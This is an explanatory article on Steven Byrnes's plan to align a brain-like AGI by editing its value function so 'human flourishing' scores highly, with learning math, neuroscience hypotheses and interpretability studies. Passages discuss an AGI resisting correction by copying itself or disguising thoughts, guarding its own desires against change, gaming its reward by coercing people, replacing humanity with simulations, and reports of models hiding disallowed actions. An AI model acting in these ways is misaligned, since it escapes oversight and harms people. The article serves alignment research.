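# Steven Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI

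## What the plan is for and the kind of AI it assumes

Steven Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment aims to give a future artificial general intelligence a motive that people could accept. Programmers would let the machine learn about the world until it had the concept of "human flourishing", then find the pattern of internal activity that represents it. They would edit the part of the machine that scores its thoughts so that this concept scores extremely high, hoping that the machine would then want human flourishing and act accordingly.

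Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can figure things out and get things done about as flexibly as people and whole societies can. Alignment means giving such a machine the motives its makers intended. Byrnes, a physicist by training, researches AGI safety in Boston as a research fellow at the Astera institute, which has supported him since August 2022. He published the plan in March 2023 as a blog post, a shorter companion to his 2022 series for newcomers, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

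Byrnes's post describes roughly what he would try if tomorrow someone published an algorithm for a brain-like AGI powerful enough to threaten human survival, and people had to act urgently. He calls it the least-bad plan he currently knows.

### What counts as success

"Mediocre" refers first to the outcome. Byrnes defines a good future as one "much better than the world today", and certainly better than a universe full of paperclips, the field's standard example of an AI turning everything it can reach into something pointless. An optimal future, whatever that would be, is a much narrower target, and he doesn't have even a vague plan for achieving it.

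Byrnes acknowledges that the case for the plan is mediocre too. He would like a technical plan with strong reasons behind it, which this one lacks, but he also has no strong reason to think it would fail.

Byrnes suggests that a fairly crude edit might give an AGI a motive somewhere near human flourishing, which is more than some of his colleagues would grant. A common view among pessimists is that nobody knows how to aim a powerful AGI at anything, so by default it would optimise something random, such as tiny molecular squiggles. Byrnes reads Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as at least 90% confident that developers would not get even remotely close to the motive they intended. His disagreement is limited to this step, and he is gloomy about the wider transition to a world with AGI in it.

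He also thinks any developer who had built this kind of machine would come up with the idea at once. If so, even people who would never recommend the edit have reason to learn what it would do.

### The assumed machine

The plan is for brain-like AGI, meaning a general AI whose learning algorithms resemble those a human brain runs during one lifetime, as opposed to evolution. Researchers might build it by reverse-engineering the brain or by discovering the same techniques independently. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a yearly review of his work, Byrnes describes the bet behind the plan, which is that human intelligence comes mainly from one big, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that nobody yet knows how it works, and that someday someone will. He treats this as a threat to prepare for. He considers large language models a different and less powerful kind of algorithm,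 a view many AI researchers reject.

"Brain-like" describes how the AI learns and implies nothing about its character. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the introductory series, Byrnes argues that if human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar algorithms, they learn different things mostly because different rewards steer them, such as high social status for humans and burying nuts for squirrels. With a different reward, the same algorithm could produce motives unlike those of any animal. Byrnes expects this to happen unless somebody works to prevent it.

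Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as model-based reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns how the world works and plans with that knowledge, while a reward signal shapes what it pursues. He suspects the plan would apply at least somewhat to any AGI in this broad category, but thinks it is probably irrelevant to a very different kind of AGI.

The agent's *world model* is a learned web of concepts and predictions that changes when a prediction is wrong. If the agent expects a ball to bounce and it lands with a thud, the model is updated to predict the thud next time. The agent builds its thoughts from this model. Byrnes uses "thought" broadly, to include a plan, a memory, a tune in the head or an idea about the meaning of life. What the agent currently perceives limits which thoughts it can have. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it, but can't think "I am now looking at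 a cat on my desk".

Each thought then gets a score, which Byrnes calls *valence*, from the *value function*, a learned component that engineers also call the critic. A thought with positive valence stays and gets stronger, and if it includes a movement, the movement tends to happen. A thought with negative valence disappears, and a planner searches, partly at random, for another. In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), Byrnes compares this process to the way a bacterium swims straight ahead while things are going well and turns in a random new direction when they are not. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then thinks of going to the café instead. Each thought gets its own score, and the person goes to the place whose thought scored higher.

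Valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions. The thought "I will keep my New Year's resolution" may score well and "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly room" badly, though both describe the same trip to the gym. Concepts can also have valence, and a *desire*, in this vocabulary, is a concept or outcome with positive valence, which pulls the agent's plans towards it. Even careful reasoning is subject to valence, because each step is another thought with a valence.

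The remaining part is the *reward function*, a fixed rule that scores what happens to the agent. Evolution supplied it in animals (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good), and programmers write it for a machine. It is mainly used to train the value function.

### How rewards turn into values

Textbook reinforcement learning has a standard recipe for that training, the temporal-difference update:

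V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, or in this case its current thought, and s′ is the next one. V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's current scores for them. The reward r is the reward function's output for the step from s to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the score. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how good s turned out to be and its old score.

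A hungry agent walking to a shop for sweets might give the walk a score of 2 and standing in the shop with sweets in hand a score of 10. The reward for the walk itself is r = 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the new score for the walk is 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7. On a second trip, the error is 6.3 and the score rises to 3.33. If the score for having the sweets stays at 10, the walk's score keeps rising towards 9 over repeated trips, even though walking brings no reward.

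This is how a wish for sweets becomes a wish to go to the shop. It also means that the reward function r affects behaviour only indirectly, because the agent chooses using V, and r matters through its past effects on V. Anyone who could edit V by hand could change what the agent wants without changing the reward function, and the plan amounts to doing that.

Byrnes does not think the brain runs this exact equation or any other current textbook algorithm. He describes the brain's valence signal as a mixture of value function and reward function. Much of the time the innate circuits pass along the critic's guess, but they can also override it. In his example, an animal that has learned to expect a nasty salty taste is now starved of salt. The learned guess is still "bad", but the innate circuits detect both the shortage and the imminent salty taste, and they output "good". Rewards in the brain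 can also depend on what the animal is thinking, whereas textbook rewards depend only on states and actions.

### Where Byrnes finds these parts in the brain

| Part | What it does | Rough location, on Byrnes's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| World model and planner | Produce thoughts, then keep or drop them | Cortex |
| Value function | Scores each thought | Basal ganglia, chiefly the striatum |
| Reward function | Applies innate rules and trains the value function | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

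The first two rows belong to what he calls the *learning subsystem*, which makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. He thinks it produces random garbage at first and learns everything useful from scratch. The last row is the *steering subsystem*, which is mostly hardwired, holds the innate drives and issues reward. The *Thought Assessors*, perhaps hundreds or thousands of trained predictors, sit between the two subsystems. Each takes the current thought as input and outputs a single score, such as how likely the person is to taste something sweet or cry soon. The most important score is valence.

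All of this is hypothesis, and Byrnes presents it as his current view, not the consensus of neuroscientists. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but offers some support for it. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely track the prediction error in the equation above. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues also found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a large stock of innate rules would need specialised hardware. Neither finding shows that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists people who would probably deny that it does, including Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex.

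The plan depends less on brain anatomy than on how the AI's components are arranged. Even if the striatum turned out to do something else, a machine with a learned world model and a separate learned critic would still have the component that Byrnes wants to edit.

### Why the reward function cannot name the goal

A goal like human flourishing is hard to write directly into the reward function, though that would be the more obvious approach. The agent's source code has a slot for the reward function, and programmers can put in anything they know how to express as code. A reader commenting on an earlier version of the proposal illustrated the difficulty by comparing two rules. A rule that rewards the agent for eating sugar needs only a simple detector. A rule that rewards it when human flourishing is increasing has to refer to a pattern in the agent's world model, and that model doesn't exist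 yet when the programmer writes the rule. Once it does exist, its concepts have no labels.

The same problem arises in animal brains. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view often means that a bird is diving at it, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that this circuit cannot get its signal from the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn a pattern for expanding dark blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold that pattern, so the circuit has no fixed place to connect. The mouse instead has a second, innate visual system in the brainstem. That system can detect expanding blobs, but nobody knows how to build a comparable detector for flourishing.

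Yet people react viscerally to things no gene could describe. The *Asterisk* essay gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The steering subsystem has no built-in concept of a scientist. On Byrnes's account, the Thought Assessors learn over years which thoughts tend to come just before which innate reactions. The link between concept and instinct therefore forms during life, and evolution never had to locate the concept.

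As another commenter observed, programmers, unlike evolution, can stop the machine partway through its learning and "rummage around" inside. The plan depends on this, and therefore on interpretability, the methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents. Byrnes is wary of relying on interpretability as a general solution. In the 2026 revision of his series, he points out that a world model might have millions of entries and would keep changing as the AGI learned. He adds that a firm that kept pausing to inspect its AGI would lose to one that didn't. The plan only requires programmers to locate one concept well enough at one moment, but the concept will keep changing afterward, and its score may change too.

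Byrnes has long considered a second approach, which leaves the value function to ordinary training and tries to design a better reward function, modeled on human social instincts. By his 2025 review he had come to see the two approaches as points on a spectrum, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. The 2023 plan intervenes after the reward function has been chosen.

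Byrnes published the earlier version on 11 May 2022 as "Controlled AGI", Post 14 of his introductory series, and has revised it since. The 2023 post is a simpler, self-contained account of part of it. Post 14 splits the work into deciding what an AGI should want and making an AGI that wants it, and covers only the second. Its running example is also an AGI that wants human flourishing, but the suggested method differs slightly. People label videos, the labels train a Thought Assessor for flourishing, and the reward function then relies on that assessor alone. Byrnes told a commenter who preferred a different goal that "human flourishing" was a placeholder, and that he was interested in how to make an AGI want any chosen thing.

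## Finding the concept and making the AI want it

Byrnes introduces the edit with a thought experiment. Someone at an impressionable age, or perhaps on a psychedelic, hears the coolest person she can think of, real or fictional, say that the moon is the best thing there is. From then on, she loves the moon. She gazes at it more, maybe collects moon-themed trading cards, and volunteers when NASA wants astronauts for a lunar trip. If a supervillain planned to blow up the moon, she would want to stop him.

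She has learned almost nothing new about the moon, but her value function now gives very positive valence to thoughts involving it. The admired person only serves to install the desire, and Byrnes told a commenter that this person is not needed after that.

People can like the moon, which is odd because the moon is neither a plan they could carry out nor a state of the world they could bring about. Yet people often give valence to bare concepts like this, and even argue over which valence is correct. Byrnes thinks this ability is part of the brain's learning algorithm, and plausibly of a future AGI's. In *Valence & Normativity*, the second post of his *Valence series*, he describes a concept's valence as a learned rule of thumb: the more a plan or an imagined future involves the concept, the more the person wants that plan or future.

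Byrnes grants that a smart moon-lover would notice that her devotion makes no sense, but he doubts that noticing this would end it. If someone says that people ought to put pebbles in their ears, a listener can keep asking why, but the reasons eventually end at something that just feels good or bad. So does private reflection about how to live. If the moon's valence is high enough compared with that of justice, friendship and food, her plans and even her philosophy will shift towards it, though Byrnes can't say exactly what she would end up doing.

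### The procedure

For the AGI, "human flourishing" takes the moon's place and a programmer takes the admired person's. The steps are:

1. Programmers train the AGI as if they cared only about capability, until it understands "human flourishing". It has to reach that point before it is willing and able to resist, for instance by making backup copies of itself or disguising its thoughts. Keeping it in a sealed-off environment could help, and so could starting with passive learning, in which the AGI predicts data but takes no actions.
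2. They look for the neural activity that encodes the concept. One way is to let the AGI watch YouTube videos and record which neurons are active when someone says the words "human flourishing".
3. They check the candidate with interpretability tools, studying when those neurons are active, when they are not, and what they connect to.
4. They edit the value function so that this activity gets an extremely high valence. They set the valence of everything else to zero, or let it fade.

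Byrnes is fairly confident that an AGI that has seen a lot of human language will have the concept, because it needs the concept to understand people who use the phrase.

### How the edited AGI would score its thoughts

Byrnes uses a deliberately simple model of valence, in which thoughts are made of pieces and a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its pieces. The thought of a teddy bear on a bed combines the valence of that particular bear, of teddy bears in general, of things on the bed and of fuzzy things. The weights depend on what the thinker is paying attention to. In symbols:

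V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the valence of one piece, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose programmers set "human flourishing" to 100 and everything else to 0. With invented weights, four thoughts might score as follows.

| Thought | Weight on "human flourishing" | Weight on everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge my battery | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recharge my battery in order to increase human flourishing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 |
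| Help a clinic treat more patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Make pictures of flourishing people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 |

The AGI would still recharge, because recharging appeals to it as a step towards flourishing, though not on its own. An agent with perfect foresight could manage with every valence except that of flourishing at zero. Byrnes thinks a real agent probably couldn't, because it would have to keep working out the point of each routine step. Brains seem to save that effort by giving such steps some valence of their own, as with the walk to the sweet shop. He therefore suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while this process gives new ones to useful habits.

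The last row shows a weakness of using a weighted average, which measures how much a thought is *about* flourishing. That can differ from how much flourishing the plan would cause. This is why the moon-lover collects trading cards. Different weights would rank the clinic above the pictures, but the formula doesn't guarantee those weights. A commenter on Post 14 similarly worried that an AI that fails to separate symbols from reality, and associates pictures of happy people with happiness, might fill the world with such pictures.

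The simple model also has trouble with thoughts about loss. The thought "a supervillain blows up the moon" includes the moon, so a plain average would make it attractive. In a footnote to the 2023 post, Byrnes suggested that such a thought has two steps, first with the moon and then without it, and that the brain responds to the change. He linked this loosely to the temporal-difference update. If "the moon is there" scores 8 and "the moon is gone" scores 0 (invented numbers again), then with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8, and the thought is unpleasant. Byrnes left out the details and said he was still somewhat unsure of them.

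In June 2026 he rewrote the corresponding part of *Valence & Normativity* and gave a different account. He now holds that only the learned guess at a thought's valence is roughly additive, and that innate drives can override that guess. He thinks this explains why people can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. Someone planning to avoid traffic may be picturing clear roads. Or they may alternate between picturing the jam and feeling relief that it won't happen, and the relief probably comes from innate drives as well. Byrnes isn't sure about all of this either.

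The revision matters because the plan relies on the hope that the AGI would hate to see human flourishing disappear, as the moon-lover would hate to lose the moon. If people's reactions to loss depend partly on innate drives, an AGI without those drives might not react the same way.

A reader of the *Valence* post doubted the additive model. Byrnes had explained one counterexample by treating "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" as a separate concept with its own positive valence, and the reader objected that anyone can make a linear rule fit by inventing new concepts. Byrnes answered that he had deliberately not justified the model, and that a weaker version, roughly linear in some circumstances, would probably be enough for the series. The plan may need more than that. A programmer can raise one concept's score if the critic adds up separate scores for separate concepts, but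 there may be no single score to raise if the critic mostly responds to combinations of concepts.

### Why "human flourishing"

Byrnes regards the best target as an open question, and the programmers could choose more than one. But he has reasons for preferring his placeholder to two better-known candidates.

One of these is *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had grown wiser together. The edited AGI would judge plans by how well they match a concept, so the concept has to resemble situations that could occur. Byrnes can picture scenes of human flourishing, but extrapolated volition makes him think of philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, and he would have no idea whether a future described to him matched it. He also thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world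 model. That counts against the goal a commenter proposed under Post 14, increasing the total subjective utility of all sentient beings weighted by their consciousness, which he sees as a complicated thought with several steps.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes warns that "human flourishing" also seems clearer to people than it would be to an AGI. The phrase largely means "good". A person deciding whether a strange scenario counts as flourishing consults their own innate reactions, and will probably say yes if the scenario seems good. The phrase therefore seems easy for people to apply to new cases. The AGI would have only its learned associations to rely on, unless its makers also gave it human-like social instincts, which would be a different plan.

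The other candidate is "I am being corrigible and helpful", where a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Byrnes is slightly sceptical that a docile helper is the right thing to build. His more technical objection is the *first-person problem*. People can show the AGI videos of Alice deceiving Bob and label them as dishonest, but the AGI needs an attitude to its *own* deceptions. When a commenter suggested that an AGI similar to Alice would conclude that its own lies were bad too, Byrnes replied that the AGI could consistently think that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob but that it should. A desire to follow human norms would help the AGI apply the same judgement to itself, but someone would first have to instil that desire.

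Another commenter proposed showing the AGI labelled videos of itself, so that it learns honesty as what observers would call honest in "AI Joe". That gives it examples in which it is the actor, but the labels still depend on what observers can see. Without very good interpretability, programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful and record its neural activity at that moment, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether the helpfulness is sincere. Labelling its actions could also teach it that getting caught in a lie is bad, but not that lying is. The AGI would also have to be free to act before anyone had fixed its motives. Byrnes wrote a series in 2024 partly to solve this problem, and ended up with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

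The concept of human flourishing is easier to find in a world model than a first-person preference is, but a desire for it is probably less safe to install. In Post 14, Byrnes argues that early AGIs *should* have first-person preferences, because an agent that minds causing harm much more than it minds harm happening elsewhere will tend to do nothing when in doubt. A desire for human flourishing doesn't include that caution.

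### Where the steps can fail

The plan assumes a period in which the AGI knows what flourishing is but can't or won't fight back. Byrnes hopes this period exists and admits that it might not, though he doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. One reader pointed out that existing models already predict people's emotional responses to pictures and texts, and argued that text alone might teach a concept like flourishing. These points give some support to the idea that the AGI would understand flourishing early.

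It is harder to know when resistance would start. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. These are language models, which Byrnes considers a different kind of AI, and they had finished training. Still, they already combine a good grasp of human concepts with some ability to hide what they are doing, so programmers shouldn't count on a long gap between the two.

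Neurons that are active when a character says "human flourishing" might encode someone saying those words, or someone saying them in a YouTube video, rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and relies on the interpretability check to catch it. The labelling scheme in Post 14 would also help, because people also mark scenes that show flourishing when nobody mentions it. Programmers could then look for activity common to those scenes and the spoken words.

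Even if programmers pick the right concept, the AGI's version of it could be too crude. A commenter on the 2023 post argued that a person who can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can't really care about happiness, and in practice ends up caring about the shape of people's mouths. Earlier in the same exchange, Byrnes had treated programmers picking the wrong concept as a separate problem, which he thought had no real human equivalent. Careful labelling can help programmers choose the right one of the AGI's concepts, but it can't supply a distinction the AGI has never learned.

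The AGI must believe that the real world is real and that videos are not. Otherwise it may be content with videos of human flourishing. Byrnes thinks teaching it the difference may take some training with a robot body, which could put a careful developer behind its competitors. This training also conflicts with the advice to keep a young AGI harmless by having it start with passive learning from videos, because moving a body gives it practice at acting.

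A commenter on Post 14 argued that a thought assessor trained on labelled videos would generalise badly. As the AGI grew more capable, people would find it increasingly hard to judge how much flourishing its plans contained, and eventually they would have no way of noticing that the assessor had gone wrong. The commenter called this a basic flaw in relying on any part of the world model. Byrnes replied that people in his scheme only label videos and don't have to analyse the AGI's plans. He would love them to be able to do that too, but fears that interpretability won't be good enough. He agreed with the main point, that nobody could tell whether the assessor was generalising wrongly.

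### Experiments on finding and editing concepts

No one can try the plan on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have found and altered concepts inside existing networks. The closest match is a study of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the agent on 250 million moves and gave it no explicit world model. They guessed that, for each square, the agent might represent the direction from which it would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

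To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activity. They used 3,000 episodes of play for training and another 1,000 for testing. A probe with just 160 parameters, given only the activity for a single square, predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given the board itself. The researchers then altered these representations and got the agent to form and carry out plans they had chosen.

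That is good evidence that people can find a concept in a reinforcement learner that nobody programmed into it, and that changing the concept can change behaviour. But Bush and colleagues had perfect labels because they could see where the agent went afterwards, and there is no comparable source of labels for flourishing. They also changed the agent's current plan, whereas Byrnes wants to change what makes plans attractive to an AI.

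The best evidence on abstract concepts comes from language models, where the outlook improved in late 2026. Many researchers had believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. They therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner *features*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

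In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during an Anthropic fellowship programme, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples shows why the plan needs its checking step. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron is easy to interpret, but the two cases share only a name. A "flourishing" neuron could likewise be easy to interpret but tied to the word rather than the concept.

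*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America article, quotes two critics of Cammarata's optimistic view. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

Size is a further problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. The plan needs only one concept, so it can work even if people understand little of the rest of the network, but checking what that concept connects to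 would get harder as the AGI grew.

Editing is easier to demonstrate. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the company had set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially high. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, ran a more precise test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user meant harm. Suppressing a single feature linked to refusal brought it back to 93%. That is a large effect for a change to one feature, though the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

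Byrnes's proposal differs from both edits. Turning up the bridge feature makes the concept more active, so the model keeps bringing up the bridge. Byrnes would leave the concept's activity alone and raise the score that a separate critic gives it. The AGI could then spend an hour thinking about batteries and still be doing it for the sake of flourishing. Language models of this kind have no separate critic to edit while they run, so experiments on them can show that a concept has causal influence but can't test the central step of the plan.

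Programmers might find it hard to verify the edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Those methods retrain a network, while Byrnes would change valences directly. But if the critic is a tangled network too, setting "everything else" to zero could leave old desires in place that ordinary tests of behaviour don't reveal.

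## Whether the desire survives further learning

Suppose the edit works, so that the AGI scores "human flourishing" at 100 and nearly everything else at zero. Byrnes thinks programmers would have to let it keep learning, because an AGI that stopped learning about the world wouldn't get anything important done. But further learning could weaken the new desire, create competing desires, or change what "human flourishing" means to the AGI.

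### When means start to look like ends

A practical AGI needs its useful habits to have some valence of their own, and nothing in the code separates things it wants for their own sake from things it wants as a means. Byrnes conceded in the 2023 post that the AGI might one day reflect on the meaning of life and choose a habit over flourishing. He hoped that a habit that gets its valence from flourishing would always end up with less valence than flourishing, so the AGI would usually choose flourishing. At a minimum, he hoped the AGI would keep some good feelings about flourishing.

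The textbook update described earlier gives this hope some support. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score of a step that leads straight to flourishing rises towards 90, and the score of the step before it rises towards 81. Derived valence is smaller than the valence of the goal itself, but not much smaller for habits close to the goal.

The equation also implies a problem that the 2023 post doesn't discuss. The process that teaches the AGI to value its habits would gradually weaken the desire for flourishing that those habits serve, because no reward maintains the edited score. If the AGI thinks about flourishing, receives no reward and moves on to a thought that scores 0, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 100 = −100. At a learning rate of 0.1, the score for flourishing drops from 100 to 90, and the next time to 81.

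In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes restates the plan and adds a way to protect the desire for flourishing from further learning. Programmers could switch off *desire-updating*, the process that keeps adjusting valences to fit the reward function. He thinks it is more realistic that they would patch the process so that the desire for flourishing can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong.

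This stops the fading, but programmers would still have to decide how weak the other desires should be. If they cap them at 50, a plan that is one-tenth about flourishing and nine-tenths about a favourite habit scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 in the weighted-average model, which beats the 50 scored by the plan to help a clinic. With a cap of 10, the habit-heavy plan scores only 19, but the AGI can rely less on habits and has to work more things out afresh. Byrnes thinks weak desires would probably be enough, and that how much this would hamper the AGI depends on how much of its competence comes from foresight and how much from habit.

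The lock also doesn't keep the meaning of "flourishing" from changing. Byrnes distinguishes two learning processes that run in parallel. One updates beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other updates desires. The lock restrains only the updates to desires, while belief updates keep revising the world model that contains the concept of flourishing.

### Would the AGI fool itself?

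An AGI that wants flourishing could take a shortcut by altering its own mind so that it sees flourishing everywhere, or believes that "human flourishing" is another word for hydrogen. Byrnes expects it not to, for the same reason that someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to her ceiling. An agent has to plan such a change, and it judges the plan by its current values. She currently values the actual moon, so she would judge the plan to be a bad one.

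The same reasoning suggests that the AGI would help protect its own desire. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a man, years into a disarmament project, who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AGI could act more directly, for instance by changing its own learning rates. Byrnes considers such self-protection a very strong default but not a certainty, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades.

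A commenter on the 2023 post objected that this mechanism protects bad values just as well as good ones. The commenter argued that people can't value what they can't perceive, and that someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead will be content with the paper one. Telling her that it isn't the moon won't help much, because she judges the correction by her current values. Those values count the paper moon as the moon, and the real moon is a distant rock that is much harder to protect, so the correction looks to her like a change for the worse.

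The commenter thought this happened all the time. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, which makes their arms bulge without adding muscle. People who value "peace and harmony" avoid every argument, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve.

Byrnes replied by separating three failures:

- Programmers attach valence to the wrong concept, the identification problem discussed earlier.
- The AGI acts on short-term preferences and gets results that are bad by its long-term ones.
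- The AGI has sound long-term preferences but acts against them out of ignorance or confusion.

Byrnes accepted that the last two could affect both people and his AGI, and put "peace and harmony" mainly under the second. He didn't think the synthol user had made a mistake about values. If the man wants giant, odd-looking arms, synthol is a reasonable way to get them, but not if he also wants to avoid a heart attack.

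The commenter didn't think short-term thinking, ignorance and valuing the wrong thing were really separate categories. If someone buys a burrito from a dubious stall, enjoys it and spends the next four hours in the bathroom, any of the three could explain the purchase. In the commenter's view, the buyer acted on a false picture of the burrito, and an accurate one would have changed the desire itself. Similarly, children who feel sick after eating too many sweets come to want something closer to what their bodies need.

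Byrnes explained the child's case differently, saying that overeating triggers an innate negative reward, which lowers the valence of eating lots of sweets. The AGI in his plan would have no such process, because he deliberately left out any correction of its desires after the single edit. He thought the commenter was applying intuitions about people to a very non-human design.

Byrnes also said he cared more about the AGI's current desires than its possible future ones, because an AGI chooses its plans by its current desires. If it released plagues and regretted it later, the regret would be no consolation. The commenter was less worried, reasoning that such a capable mind should foresee that it might come to value people. He or she expected any attempt to load good values and lock them in to fail, because either the AGI would work around the lock or a less constrained AGI would outcompete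 it. Its desires would then develop where nobody could observe them.

Byrnes's point about the single edit shows that the AGI would not go through the child's kind of correction, but not that it could do without it. If its idea of flourishing is shallow, nothing comparable to feeling sick will push it towards a better one. Learning about the world might help, but when a moon-lover finds out that the moon is a rock, her valence could follow the rock, stay with the white circle or split between them. Her refusal to deceive herself doesn't settle which of these happens, because the change comes from ordinary learning and not from a plan she could reject.

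### How the concept could drift

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls deciding what a concept means in new situations *concept extrapolation*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says cases range from easy ones, such as a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to hard ones, where the whole way of describing the world has changed and it may be unclear what to do. He regards the problem as the very centre of alignment.

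For Byrnes's AGI, "human flourishing" is a loose set of learned associations, and no possible future matches all of them. In Post 14 he imagines an AGI that wipes out humanity and runs an endless modified version of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated people's everyday lives. The game probably matches flourishing poorly, but it might still match it better than anything the AGI could achieve with real people, who fall ill and quarrel.

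Suppose the concept consists of four associations, and the AGI rates how well two futures fit each one. The numbers are invented.

| Association | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Looking healthy and happy | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Living in thriving communities | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Making their own choices | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Being physically real | 1.0 | 0 |

If all four associations count equally, real people match the concept at 0.775 and simulated people at 0.70. With the valence locked at 100, the AGI prefers real people by 77.5 to 70. Suppose it then spends years among people who live much of their lives online, and physical reality comes to matter less to the concept. If the first three associations now count for 0.3 each and the last for 0.1, real people score 73 and simulated people 84, so the AGI now prefers simulated people even though the valence is still locked at 100.

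A commenter in the forum discussion *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives a similar example of an AI that keeps learning and concludes that what people mean by "human" also mostly applies to some kinds of artificial mind. The concept could also be too rigid. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might stop people and society from ever changing, because changed people would match its concept less well. In his 2023 plan, he offers no way to control any of this and simply hopes for the best.

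Byrnes doesn't expect the AGI's world to stay stable, so its concepts may change too. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, his January 2025 review of an argument about sudden leaps in AI ability, centres on *autonomous learning*, in which an AI works out for itself which new ideas make sense. Optimists think that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful can apply that motivation in many kinds of situation. The review gives the pessimistic reply that the motivation may not survive when learning repeatedly changes the AI's concepts, ideas and available options.

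### Too much updating or too little

Programmers could remove the lock and let a reward function keep correcting the AGI's desires. Byrnes compares these desires to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". The longer the training runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward depends partly on human feedback, an AGI could get a high score by kidnapping people's families to force them to approve. This is *specification gaming*, and Byrnes says he can find a way to game any written reward function for human well-being.

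He calls it *over-sculpting* to let this process run too far and *under-sculpting* to stop it too soon. The edit is at the extreme under-sculpted end. It greatly reduces the AGI's incentive to game the reward, but leaves nothing to correct the concept when it changes. A smaller problem is *path-dependence*, which means that the desires an AGI ends up with can depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes thinks this applies more to an AGI that locks in its own desires than to one whose programmers choose what to lock. An over-sculpted AGI at least has a reward function that people can read and reason about in advance.

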